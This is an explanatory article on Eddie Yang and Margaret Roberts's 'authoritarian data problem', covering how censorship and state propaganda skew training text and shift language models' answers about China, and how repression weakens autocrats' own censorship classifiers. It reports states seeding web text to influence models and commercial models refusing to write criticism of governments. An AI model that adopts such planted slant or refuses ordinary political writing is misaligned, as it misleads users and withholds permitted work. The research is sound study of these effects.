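# Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts on how authoritarian censorship corrupts AI training data

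## What censorship and fear do to the text people leave behind

In political science, the authoritarian data problem is the claim that AI systems inherit the distortions that authoritarian states create in their training data. AI systems learn their behaviour from text and other records that people produce. Where a state censors, publishes propaganda and punishes critics, those records give a false picture of what people think and know. The phrase is the title of an essay by Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts, who were both at the University of California, San Diego, when it appeared. Yang was a doctoral candidate in political science and later moved to Purdue University. Roberts, a professor of political science and data science, had studied Chinese internet censorship for about ten years.

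*The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts, 2023) describes data moving in two directions. Censorship and propaganda make text from autocracies more uniform, and developers in democracies who train on that text carry the uniformity into their own models. In the other direction, autocracies can use what people in democracies freely write to train tools of repression. A censor who wants a program to recognise attacks on the leadership needs examples of such attacks, and the open internet abroad has many of them. The *Journal of Democracy*, on its author page *Margaret E. Roberts*, summarises the essay more bluntly, saying that autocracies "have the advantage" because they gather valuable data from democracies, while democracies inevitably take in data tainted by repression.

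Yang and Roberts asked scholars and policymakers to study the two flows together, and laid out a research agenda on political influences on AI. Yang later described this research in more detail in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (2024), which calls for social scientists to use quantitative and qualitative methods to establish how propaganda and repression alter the data, and then to propose ways of reducing the damage. Yang doubts that better algorithms, more computing power or more data will be enough, and mentions one early experiment, "alignment assemblies", where ordinary citizens deliberate about how AI should behave. It is hard to see how an assembly in one country could restore what people in another were too afraid to write. Yang's dissertation, *Automating Autocracy*, examines how authoritarian institutions shape AI's behaviour and performance, how AI affects authoritarian politics,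 and how the interaction of the two reaches democracies.

The term "authoritarian data problem" has since acquired another meaning. Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* uses it for a handicap that autocrats impose on themselves. Citizens under repression behave strategically, which leaves less useful information in the data and makes the regime's own AI perform worse. The argument is older than this use of the term. An abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), two months before the essay came out, already describes it as a trade-off. Here, "spillover" means the effect of one state's censorship and propaganda on models built elsewhere, and "information loss" means the shortage of honest or dissenting text that a regime's own AI suffers. The distinction matters because spillover harms democracies, while information loss harms the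 autocrat and is hard to reconcile with the journal's line about autocracies having the advantage.

Both claims depend on how AI systems learn from training data, the examples that shape their behaviour. A language model predicts what comes next at each point in an enormous body of text, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right continuation more likely. The model therefore tends to produce wording that recurs in the text, and an opinion that nobody wrote down has no such influence. A classifier, such as a program that sorts posts into permitted and forbidden, learns from posts that someone has already sorted, so it learns little about kinds of post that rarely appear among them. Developers can't simply collect text in the same language from somewhere freer, because more than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China, as Yang points out, and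 eight in ten Russian speakers live in Russia.

### Fear, friction and flooding

Different methods of repression affect a body of text in different ways, and the terms for these methods come from Roberts's earlier work. They appear in the doctoral thesis *Fear, Friction, and Flooding* (2014) and organise the book *Censored* (2018). Roberts defined them in 2017 for the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China. Fear is censorship that threatens punishment, friction makes information harder to get and spread, and flooding distracts from information or dilutes it.

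The book asks why a capable state tolerates gaps in China's Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites, when commercial software can easily get round it. Roberts argues that the gaps serve the state. This censorship works like a tax, making some information take more time, money and effort to get, and most people do not care enough about politics to bother. In *China is weaponizing online distraction*, an interview with the political scientist Henry Farrell, Roberts explained that internet users are mostly impatient, so small differences in ease of access have large effects on what they read. The authorities slow down or block sites, remove posts, reorder search results, and pay people or run bots to fill social media with other topics, and few readers notice. Open censorship is riskier, because people learn from it that the government has something to hide and may go looking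 for it. On this account, the state uses fear mainly against journalists, activists and others who would seek out the information anyway.

One of the book's tests uses the Chinese authorities' sudden block of Instagram on the mainland on 29 September 2014, three days after protests began in Hong Kong. William Hobbs and Roberts had collected 419,279 Instagram posts from that September and October which carried a mainland location tag. Anyone who still posted from the mainland after the block must have been using a virtual private network (VPN), software that routes traffic through a computer abroad, so the tags show who evaded the block. The number of different users per day in the sample fell overnight from 6,368 to 3,376, or 53 per cent of the earlier figure. Many of those who remained must have been new to evasion, since an app called VPN Express rose in a single day from 1,229th to sixth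 among iPhone downloads in China. New Twitter accounts from the mainland jumped by more than 600 per cent, while Hong Kong, which the firewall does not cover, had no such jump. Most of the newcomers followed entertainers and athletes at first, but views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages on political subjects also rose sharply.

The result supports Roberts's account of friction but also shows its limit. China did not then punish ordinary users for running a VPN, so fear is a poor explanation for the half who left. However, location tags record only what people did, not what they felt, and people who tag their posts are not a random sample. The half who stayed had a habit to protect, and the block was abrupt. In Stanford APARC's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*, Roberts says people will go to the trouble of getting around censorship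 in a crisis or when the censorship becomes visible, which she calls the "Achilles heel" of friction. Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China*, found the same during the pandemic, when people who were following the news closely also came across sensitive material unrelated to the virus.

*Censored* is about how censorship affects readers, but the methods it describes also leave different defects in the text used to train models.

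When fear stops people from posting something, no archive can recover it, however quickly it collects posts. Some people also write praise they do not mean, which looks the same to a machine as sincere praise. A Chinese collection can therefore contain too little criticism and too much approval even if no censor has touched it. In a conversation with the political scientist Rory Truex, in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Roberts attributed information loss to self-censorship, because people who censor themselves supply no examples of what is sensitive. Yang has tested how this problem affects automated censors.

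Friction mostly affects text that already exists. A deleted post may survive in the files of a researcher who copied it in time. A blocked site stays online, but mainland readers do not quote it, link to it or add to it, and over the years it becomes smaller relative to its permitted rivals. Baidu Baike, a government-backed encyclopedia, has many times more entries than Chinese-language Wikipedia, with which Roberts and Yang later compared it. Friction also changes who writes. Before the Instagram block, by Hobbs and Roberts's rough estimate, about 0.026 per cent of mainland internet users tweeted on a given day, against 1.7 per cent in Hong Kong. Only 39 per cent of the mainland users in their Twitter sample had set their accounts to Chinese, compared with 99 per cent on Sina Weibo, the domestic equivalent. The uncensored mainland text on foreign platforms therefore comes from a small, unusually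 international group and cannot simply replace what is missing from domestic platforms.

Friction also affects official records. Teo (2026), in *Closed by Default*, interviewed 21 activists, journalists and academics in Singapore, who described crime statistics lumped into broad categories, years that did not match from one release to the next, and figures published as images or PDF files that computers cannot easily read. Although nobody had banned the data, the interviewees had learned to work around these obstacles or to stop asking.

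Flooding adds text by repeating official phrases in newspapers, on government sites and in comments by paid posters who pretend to be members of the public. Yang notes that such comments are hard to tell from genuine discussion, so a developer cannot simply filter them out. The aim may once have been to distract human readers, but the text remains afterward. Roberts told Truex that posts of this kind "will feed the training data that will produce the next model", and said that Russia had already put up websites in the hope that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, would collect them. Yang, Roberts and five colleagues examined empirically whether the repetition changes models' output in a 2026 paper in *Nature*.

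### Preference falsification and the dictator's dilemma

The false praise is what the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. His book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, as cited in Econlib's *The prevalence of preference falsification*, defines it as showing other people a preference that one does not privately hold. The private preference is what a person would express without social pressure. Self-censorship is a related case in which the person says nothing at all.

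Kuran developed the idea to explain why revolutions take everyone by surprise. Kuran (1989) argued that people who come to dislike their government tend to hide it as long as the opposition looks weak, so a government that seems unshakeable may fall after a slight rise in the opposition's apparent size. In an invented example, ten people all privately want a change. One speaks out whatever happens. Two will speak once two others have, the next waits for three, the next for four, and so on up to the last, who waits for nine. Only the first person speaks, and the government appears to have nine supporters out of ten. But if one of the two who were waiting for two others becomes slightly bolder and will speak after just one, that person speaks, then the other does, and each remaining person follows until all ten have spoken. Until the second person spoke, the public record was identical in both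 cases. Kuran applied the same reasoning to the Arab uprisings in *The Politics of Revolutionary Surprise*, published by Project Syndicate.

A ruler relies on the same record as everyone else, which leads to what the economist Ronald Wintrobe called the dictator's dilemma. The more a ruler represses people, the less he can know about what they think, because they hide it out of fear. Talgatova (2026), in *Information Control in Autocracies*, observes that he still needs credible information about the intentions of rivals within the elite to manage them, and information about the public's grievances to manage the public. Yang's information loss is a version of this problem with a machine in place of the ruler. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) introduced Yang's research this way, as evidence on trade-offs that scholars of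 autocracy already knew about.

Researchers have tried to measure falsification with list experiments, which let people answer a sensitive question without revealing their own answer. They split respondents at random into two groups. People in the first group see a list of harmless items and report how many they agree with, but not which ones. People in the second group see the same list with the sensitive item added. The share of people who agree with the sensitive item is the second group's average minus the first group's. In Russia in January 2015, respondents supported 1.11 of three listed politicians on average, and 1.92 of four when the list also included Vladimir Putin. The difference, 0.81, puts Putin's support at 81 per cent, compared with 86 per cent when interviewers asked directly.

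In China the gaps are usually larger. *What We Know About Public Opinion in China* (Truex, 2025) reviews an online survey by Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg which estimated that 24.5 to 26.5 per cent of respondents censored themselves. It also reviews one by Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick in which support for Xi Jinping was about 95 per cent under direct questions but between 65 and 70 per cent in a list experiment. Other studies that Truex cites found a much smaller gap or none. Most of this work relies on online panels, which overrepresent young, urban and educated people.

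Li, Lü and colleagues (2026), in *The shadow of social desirability bias*, had better evidence from a list experiment in a nationally representative face-to-face survey from 2015. It asked respondents how many groups they trusted from a list of doctors, scientists, teachers, lawyers and, for half the sample, county or district officials. The estimate of trust in the officials was 23.4 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 18.4 to 28.4. A direct question in a different survey in 2014 had given 37.8 per cent. But that question used a scale from 0 to 10, on which Li and colleagues counted 6 and above as trust, so part of the 14-point difference depends on that cutoff. It is also much safer to express distrust of county officials than of Xi.

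A more basic objection comes from Russia. In 2020–22, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues repeated their 2015 experiment and found Putin 9 to 23 points less popular in most lists than in direct answers (*Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, 2023). They then ran the same kind of list on Fidel Castro, whom Russians have no evident reason to lie about. In March 2021 Castro's support was 56 per cent when they asked directly and 34 per cent by list. The likely cause is artificial deflation, a tendency to undercount that grows with the length of the list, and Frye and colleagues judged Putin to be roughly as popular as the polls suggested. If Chinese respondents undercount to the same degree, most of a 25-to-30-point gap could be an artefact. Lists can also understate the gap, because respondents who realise what the longer list is for may still hide their views. The Chinese figures are therefore good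 evidence that direct answers overstate support, but they don't reliably show by how much.

Silence and false praise also tend to come from different people. Comparing four earlier studies, Li and colleagues found that better-educated and richer Chinese are less likely to refuse a sensitive question but more likely to falsify the answer, while poorer and rural respondents more often decline to answer, perhaps in some cases because they do not understand the question. If people write online as they answer surveys, the text over-represents insincere approval from one part of society and contains little from another. That is a large assumption, because survey respondents must say something to a stranger, whereas nobody has to post. Keeping quiet is easier online, so survey percentages cannot be used to correct a collection of posts.

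## How censored and state-scripted text shapes language models

The first evidence that censorship can pass from training data into a model came from *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts 2021), which compared Baidu Baike with Chinese-language Wikipedia. China has blocked all of Chinese-language Wikipedia since May 2015. Baike is open to mainland readers, but it reviews edits before publishing them, requires editors to register their real names, and accepts only government outlets as sources on sensitive subjects. It had no article on the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown or the activist Chen Guangcheng. When Yang and Roberts tried to create a page for Wu'erkaixi, a leader of the 1989 protests, the site returned an error. Baike was still attractive to developers who needed a lot of Chinese text, because it had 16 million entries, 16 times as many as Chinese-language Wikipedia.

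Many language programs at the time started from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words. Training gives similar lists to words used in similar contexts. Other researchers had already published embeddings for both encyclopedias, made with the same algorithm and 300 numbers per word. Each list can be pictured as an arrow in 300-dimensional space. The closeness of two words is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

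Yang and Roberts scored each political word by its closeness to a list of positive words and a list of negative ones:

score of a word = (average cosine with the positive words) − (average cosine with the negative words)

Embeddings from separate training runs do not share a centre or a scale, so Yang and Roberts first standardised both sets. They then compared ten groups of related words. The effect size for a group is its average score in the Baike embeddings minus its average score in the Wikipedia embeddings, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. They ran the comparison with two pairs of word lists. One pair followed party propaganda, with synonyms of stability and prosperity against synonyms of chaos and decline. The other came from a general dictionary of Chinese evaluative words. In the table, a minus sign means that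 Baike was less favourable than Wikipedia, and an asterisk marks a p-value of 0.05 or less.

| Word group | Propaganda words | General evaluative words |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62* | 0.06 |
| Democracy | −0.50* | −0.56* |
| Election | −0.27 | −0.33* |
| Collective action | −0.66* | −0.09 |
| Figures the party denounces | −0.91* | 0.50 |
| Social control | 0.70* | 0.68* |
| Surveillance | 0.09 | 0.73* |
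| Chinese Communist Party | 1.05* | 1.39* |
| Historical events | 0.14 | 0.27* |
| Figures the party praises | 0.59* | 1.17* |

"Democracy" and related words were about half a standard deviation less favourable in Baike than in Wikipedia on both measures. Baike linked freedom and collective action more closely with the propaganda words for chaos and decline, but not with negative words in general. Embeddings from the *People's Daily*, the party newspaper, differed from Wikipedia in much the same way.

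The result for dissidents was odd, because they were closer to the propaganda list's negative words in Baike but not to negative words in general. Yang and Roberts suspected that Baike contained too little about these people for the algorithm to learn anything definite. Of the 18 figures, 12 had more pages linking to them on Wikipedia than on Baike, even though Wikipedia is much smaller.

Yang and Roberts then tested the embeddings on a practical task, judging whether a news headline is positive or negative. They labelled about 5,000 general headlines by hand and trained three kinds of classifier on the positive and negative ones, each in a Baike version and a Wikipedia version. They tested these on a separate collection of headlines that contained the political words. Overall accuracy was similar for the two encyclopedias. With the best classifier, a small neural network, it was 82.8 per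 cent for Baike and 81.6 per cent for Wikipedia, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen Baike and missed its slant. The two versions made different mistakes. The Baike versions rated headlines about freedom, democracy, elections and collective action lower than the Wikipedia versions did, and headlines about the party's heroes higher. One Baike version marked as negative a headline in which Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, hoped that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan did. The shifts were modest and mostly shrank with a better classifier. For freedom, the difference in sentiment score was −0.13 with the simplest method and −0.04 with the neural network.

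Yang and Roberts concede that they cannot separate the effect of censorship from other differences between the sites. Few people in mainland China bypass the block, so Wikipedia's editors mostly live elsewhere and may hold different opinions. Censorship has also affected Wikipedia. After an earlier block in 2005, contributions fell even among people who could still reach the site.

### From state news to commercial models

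States also add text, a tactic known as flooding. In the 2026 *Nature* paper *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues asked whether such text changes the answers of commercial models that the Chinese state does not control. They used two collections of state-coordinated media, meaning news text that the state scripts or curates. The first held about 530,000 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and the second held about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

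They first looked for this text in CulturaX, an open training collection derived from Common Crawl, with about 189 million Chinese documents. A document counted as a match if its five-word sequences overlapped enough with those of a state article. Two research assistants read pairs just above the cutoff and judged that 86 and 95 per cent of them involved copying. More than 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent, matched. The rate was between 3.28 and 23.98 per cent among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, depending on the keyword, and close to the average among documents about soccer or the weather. Only 12 per cent of the matches came from known government or news sites, so excluding those sites would leave most of the copied text in the training data.

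These percentages are shares of pages, not words, and most of the matching pages shared only some passages with a state article. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the team's summary for general readers in Good Authority, describes state-produced news as 41 times more common in the data than Chinese-language Wikipedia. That figure compares state text copied anywhere on the web with pages on Wikipedia's own site. When Waight and colleagues searched for copied Wikipedia text the same way, the ratio was 12.

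The companies do not publish their training data, so the second study tested what their models had memorised. Waight and colleagues chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and about as many typical of other Chinese web text. They gave a model the first ten words of each phrase and measured how closely it reproduced the rest. Five GPT and Claude models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary phrases. The state phrases were not easier to guess, since only 6 per cent of their openings had a single continuation in CulturaX, compared with 44 per cent of the ordinary openings. The models had therefore very probably trained on this text, though memorising a phrase does not necessarily change how a model answers a political question.

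The third study tested that step. A language model first goes through pretraining, a long training on huge amounts of text, and then post-training, which shapes how it answers. Waight and colleagues could not repeat the pretraining of a commercial model, so they continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13b, a model that Meta had released and that had seen very little Chinese. They made three versions, each with a different kind of Chinese text:

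- scripted news;
- unscripted news from state-controlled media, with the same mix of topics, years and article lengths;
- general web text from CulturaX, without documents that resembled the state collections.

All three versions then received the same English post-training. GPT-4o compared their answers to 144 questions about China with those of a Llama 2 model that had received only that post-training.

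All three kinds of text made the answers in Chinese more favourable to the government, and scripted news had the largest effect. After only 6,400 examples, the version trained on scripted news gave the more favourable answer almost 80 per cent of the time. After 64,000, when asked whether China is an autocracy, it called China a democratic country. The version trained on unscripted news also denied that China is an autocracy but described the system as a hybrid, and the version trained on general web text called China autocratic, as the original model did. The effect of scripted news was strongest in Chinese and also large in Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese. English answers shifted less.

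If commercial models were trained on similar material, their answers about China should also be more favourable in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, Waight and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages and translated the answers so that the nine research assistants comparing them could not tell which language had been used. For questions about China, the research assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3 per cent of the time. For other questions, the figure was 52.8 per cent, close to chance. With a larger set of questions and a language model as the judge, the share for China ranged from 68.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet to 88.2 per cent for Claude Opus. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but they showed no clear pattern for Britain or the United States.

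Researchers' questions can be artificial, so the fifth study used real ones that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party. It took 822 from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The same gap appeared in every model. Based on a hand-coded sample, an estimated 1.7 per cent or so of the Chinese-language conversations in WildChat concerned Chinese politics. In nearly half of those, users asked ChatGPT to write something, such as a school essay or a text for work, and in 30 per cent they asked for information or an opinion. Users may therefore share some of the slanted text under their own names.

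The last study covered 37 countries, not including China, that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of their national language. Waight and colleagues asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions, in that language and in English, and compared the gap between the answers with the country's score on the World Press Freedom Index. In countries with less press freedom, answers in the local language favoured the government more, relative to answers in English. The pattern did not appear when they asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so it is not a general tendency to be positive in languages such as Turkmen or Vietnamese. But this is a correlation, and part of it may come from the countries with a free press. Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that competing news outlets produce more negative news, which would make answers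 about a democracy more critical in its own language than in English.

The paper's models were old by the time it appeared, so the team repeated three of the studies on models that were recent in spring 2026, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Their *Model Audit* found that all nine models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, still gave more favourable answers in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions. The *Cross-National Audit* again found more favourable answers in the languages of countries with less press freedom.

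The *Memorization Evidence* page reports higher memorisation in newer and larger models, but the team gave the new models an extra instruction to continue the text without comment, which may explain part of the rise. Unlike the original paper, the two audits also drop questions that a model refused to answer. This has little effect on the results for GPT-5.5, which refused 2.5 per cent of the cross-national questions, but DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6 per cent, probably not at random, so dropping them could skew its results.

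### Other explanations for the language gap

Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each result has other possible explanations. One is that people who write in Chinese view China more favourably than people who write in English, whatever the state does. The Llama experiment gives this some support, since even general Chinese web text moved the answers in the government's favour. Part of the gap in commercial models probably does not come from scripted news.

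Scripted news had a larger effect than unscripted news, even though both sets of articles were in Chinese, came from the same years and had similar topics and lengths. These similarities rule out language as the reason for the difference, and largely rule out subject matter. The main remaining explanation is how the scripts present events. But the topic categories were as broad as "local politics", so the scripted articles may still have covered more flattering events.

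None of the experiment's three collections was free of the state's influence. The unscripted articles came from state-controlled newspapers. The general web sample excluded copies of state text, but many of its writers presumably still faced deletion and had reasons to censor themselves. If that sample makes a model friendlier to the government, the cause could be sincere patriotism or the absence of criticism that people were afraid to write. A fourth version trained on uncensored Chinese text, such as text from Taiwan, would have helped distinguish these causes.

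Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, put the same questions to models in Simplified characters, the main script of the mainland, and in Traditional characters, the main script of Taiwan and Hong Kong. The words and grammar were identical, so translation could not cause a difference in the answers. They also built a classifier that identified text from censored sources with 91 per cent accuracy. Every model they tested showed censorship bias, their term for a tendency to reflect the views that survive censorship, and the bias was worse in Simplified characters. When they asked ChatGPT about the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China, it described festivals, farming and "some tense relations" with Han people in Simplified characters, but surveillance, camps and genocide in Traditional characters.

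Taiwanese writers are not neutral about Beijing either, so this gap doesn't measure censorship alone. It may also understate the slant, because the baseline that Ahmed and colleagues used probably carries some of it too. In the Llama experiment, scripted news in Simplified characters also had a large effect on answers in Traditional characters.

Post-training could also explain why a model answers differently in different languages. It cannot account for the differences among the Llama versions, which all received the same post-training, but commercial developers may make a model more cautious in one language than in another. Ahmed and colleagues describe a study by Aleksandra Urman and Mykola Makhortykh of how chatbots' safeguards handle questions about the Russian government. Google's chatbot in particular followed known Russian information controls more closely when the question was in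 Russian. Post-training can also narrow a language gap. When Waight and colleagues translated their post-training examples into Chinese, the scripted news had a weaker effect.

The 37-country result is harder to explain by deliberate post-training, because an American company has no obvious reason to make its model praise the government of Turkmenistan in Turkmen. Neglect is more plausible. If developers train models to give balanced answers mostly in English, that training may transfer poorly to languages with little text, some of which are spoken in unfree countries. Even then, the slant that post-training failed to correct most likely came from pretraining text.

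The size of the effect in commercial models is unknown. Text from late in training tends to influence a model more, and Llama 2 was trained on the state's articles at the very end of its pretraining, whereas a commercial model's training data mixes them with everything else. Waight and colleagues therefore present the experiment as showing a plausible mechanism, and they obtained similar results with the newer Llama 3.1. They also acknowledge that their two collections capture only some of the state's direct influence on the media and almost none of its indirect influence. The 1.64 per cent is therefore an underestimate, but the Llama experiment also used more tightly controlled text than most of what a commercial model is trained on. The team writes in Good Authority that it has no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence language models in the past.

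The *Nature* studies also provide much more evidence about what a state adds than about what it removes. The first three follow scripted or curated text from the web into a model, and none of the six varies how much the censors delete. The press freedom comparison combines both kinds of control. The encyclopedia study is better evidence on removal, because Baike's missing pages and its thin coverage of dissidents are gaps in the data itself. Yang and Roberts could see what was missing by comparing Baike with Wikipedia, but most censored text has no uncensored counterpart to compare it with.

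### Censorship that companies build in

Chinese companies also censor their models deliberately, which can produce answers similar to those caused by censored training data. Ahmed and colleagues explain that a language model may operate legally in mainland China only after passing tests of its adherence to "core socialist values". To comply, a company can use post-training to teach the model to refuse or give the official line, or it can add separate software that blocks questions or deletes answers in the app. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* documents overt blocking by such software and argues that post-training alone is too unreliable to satisfy strict censorship rules. This blocking disappears when someone runs a published model on their own computer, but refusals learned in post-training remain. *R1dacted* (2025) assembled a large set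 of political questions that DeepSeek's R1 model censored and other models did not, and concluded that the censorship probably came from choices made in training or post-training.

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 political questions to models from inside and outside China. The Chinese models refused far more often, and their answers were shorter and less accurate. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the language mattered less than where the model came from. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and also found that the descriptions varied with the developer's region and the language.

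This is compatible with the argument of Waight and colleagues, who hold a model's origin constant by comparing its answers in two languages. But it also shows that their measure would miss a slant that is the same in every language. In the *Model Audit*, DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answer was more favourable in only 59 per cent of comparisons, because its English answers about China were already strongly favourable.

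The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) shows how hard it can be to tell the routes apart. The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten commercial models to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. It sent the requests from an address in Australia. On average, the models refused 14 per cent of requests about countries with permissive speech laws and 34 per cent of those about countries with restrictive ones. The Board warns that this could amount to "censorship-by-proxy", in which a government's speech restrictions reach users in other countries through a model. It does not determine the cause, but mentions training data, post-training and deliberate restrictions as possibilities.

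Two details suggest that learned praise is not the main cause. First, when the models gave an opinion, they were more likely to recommend supporting permissive governments. They also advised against protesting under restrictive ones, but often because of the danger to the protester. Second, refusals varied greatly between companies. The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech* reports that xAI's Grok 4 Fast and Google's Gemini 3 Flash refused no flyers, while Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama and DeepSeek accounted for much of the gap. These companies probably draw on much of the same web text, so the differences more likely come from how each one trains its model to handle risky requests.

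## Why repression weakens a state's own automated censors

A chatbot can satisfy Chinese regulators by avoiding politics, but a program that deletes political posts has to recognise them. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, the Hong Kong activist and former legislator Nathan Law (2026) explains that platforms such as Weibo and WeChat adopted these programs because human reviewers could not keep up with about a billion internet users. People disagreed for several years about whether repression would make such tools better or worse before anyone tested it.

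The historian Yuval Noah Harari (2018), in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, expected AI to favour dictators. He saw democracy and dictatorship as two systems for processing data. In the twentieth century nobody could process all of a country's information in one place fast enough, which is one reason the Soviet Union made worse decisions than the United States. Machine learning works better with more data, and a dictator can ignore privacy, so a full database on a billion people should produce better algorithms than partial records on a million. The desire to concentrate all information, once a handicap for dictators, might become a "decisive advantage".

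Harari's example was a government that orders everyone to have their DNA sequenced and to share their medical records. People can falsify what they say and officials can falsify what they report, even if nobody can falsify their DNA. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) based their reply, *Spirals of Delusion*, on this weakness, arguing that every government needs feedback on whether its policies work. Democracies get it from voters and critics, while autocracies frighten the people who could supply it. In early 2020, officials in Wuhan kept reporting "no new cases" until their political meetings were over. A machine that learns from such records will repeat the leader's own prejudices to him, and if it also deletes complaints, he loses one of his few sources of bad news. Democracies have biased algorithms too, but people harmed by those algorithms can protest.

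Neither side had measured anything. Farrell later wrote on Crooked Timber that the essay's arguments were "better described as plausibility claims". Yang, who had independently reached a similar position, tested the narrower question of whether a program trained on text from a repressive country can still identify the posts that the country's censors want to remove.

### Yang's experiment

Yang presented *The Digital Dictator's Dilemma* at Stanford in April 2023. The 2025 version, *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, reports the same main results. Farrell and the writer Cory Doctorow described the earlier draft in blog posts in July 2023. Doctorow's post, on Pluralistic, was titled *The surprising truth about data-driven dictatorships*. Neither the posts nor Yang's abstracts give accuracy figures, so they show the direction of each effect but not its size. Yang's dissertation was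 under embargo until 19 September 2026, and its abstract has no figures either.

Yang started with about 10 million Weibo posts. According to Doctorow, they came from the start of the pandemic, before platforms had to censor posts about it, and Yang treated them as a sample of what people say when they speak freely. Yang had also obtained the model that a Chinese social media company, which neither account names, used to judge how politically sensitive a post is. Yang used this model to score all the posts and measured a classifier's accuracy by how closely it agreed with those scores.

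Yang then altered the data to imitate repression. Under simulated self-censorship, people never publish posts that the company's model would flag. Under simulated preference falsification, they publish something other than what they think. Yang could vary how common each behaviour was and see how well a classifier learned from the resulting posts. To imitate a crisis, Yang simulated people no longer hiding their views, so a classifier trained on cautious posts had to classify candid ones.

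The classifier's accuracy fell as repression incre, and it fell furthest in the crisis. Adding more posts from the same repressed source barely helped, but adding Chinese users' Twitter posts, which the Chinese government could not censor, improved accuracy considerably. Doctorow reports that the classifier was still far less accurate than one trained on the unaltered posts.

Doctorow also says the system misjudges the public mood. In the abstracts, Yang claims only that AI gets worse at censorship, which is a different task from estimating how many people are angry. The experiment therefore supports one part of the case against Harari but mostly leaves open the larger question of whether AI helps dictators make decisions.

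### Why a crisis is the hardest test

A simple example with invented numbers shows how these results can arise together. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of critical post, such as complaints about local officials, jokes about the leader and calls to protest. Repression removes five kinds entirely from the training data. The classifier catches 80 per cent of posts of the remaining kinds and 10 per cent of posts of the removed kinds, perhaps because the latter share a few words with posts in the training data. Recall is the share of all critical posts that the classifier catches.

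| Illustrative situation | Five kinds in the training data | Five missing kinds | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm times | 80% | Nobody posts them | 80% |
| Crisis | 80% | 10% | 45% |
| Crisis, after adding domestic posts | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Crisis, after adding foreign posts | 80% | 60% for three kinds, 10% for two | 60% |

In calm times people write only the five familiar kinds of post, so recall is 80 per cent. In a crisis they write all ten kinds, and recall falls to 45 per cent, the average of 80 per cent for the familiar kinds and 10 per cent for the others. The classifier has not changed, but the posts now differ from those it was trained on, which engineers call distribution shift.

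More domestic posts give the classifier more examples of the five kinds already in its training data. Even if recall on those rises to 90 per cent, overall recall in a crisis reaches only 50 per cent. Foreign posts add examples of three missing kinds. Although the classifier learns these less well, overall recall rises from 45 to 60 per cent, still well short of the 80 per cent it would reach if trained on all ten kinds.

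The example also shows why greater repression does more damage. Each additional kind of criticism missing from the training data lowers recall in a crisis by 7 percentage points, so a regime that silenced eight kinds would catch only 24 per cent of critical posts. Recall in calm times would stay at 80 per cent, so a censor who tested the program then would see no problem. In practice, some people take risks even in calm times. If their posts are all of the missing kinds and make up a tenth of critical posts in calm times, recall in those times falls to 73 per cent. This fits Yang's finding that accuracy drops with repression generally, and further in a crisis.

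*Unlocking the Wisdom of Large Language Models* (2024) makes the same argument about language models. If developers remove undesirable text before training, the model may be unable to recognise the content it is supposed to control. The book argues this by analogy with other machine-learning results and does not test it on censors.

A censor's classifier fails when posts are unfamiliar, whether or not they are sincere. It therefore hardly matters to the censor whether people reveal their true preferences in a crisis, a premise that one reader of Farrell's post disputed. Chang and colleagues found that more people in China got around the firewall during the pandemic, which gives some support to the premise that people behave differently online in a crisis. But those people were reading blocked material, which is much safer than posting it.

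### How far the simulation can be trusted

Part of the result follows from the experiment's design. If Yang removes sensitive posts from the training data and then tests the classifier on all posts, accuracy is very unlikely to rise, so the experiment mainly measures how far it falls.

Yang's simulation suggests that adding more domestic data does not solve the problem. This finding is more informative because it could have gone the other way. Suppose that repression silences 99 of every 100 critical posts without removing any kind completely. A collection a hundred times larger would then contain as many critical posts as the original would have without repression. In a country as large as China, that might be enough, unless the surviving posts were unlike the missing ones, for example because the people who still speak out write in code. The result therefore depends on how realistically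 the simulation models who goes silent.

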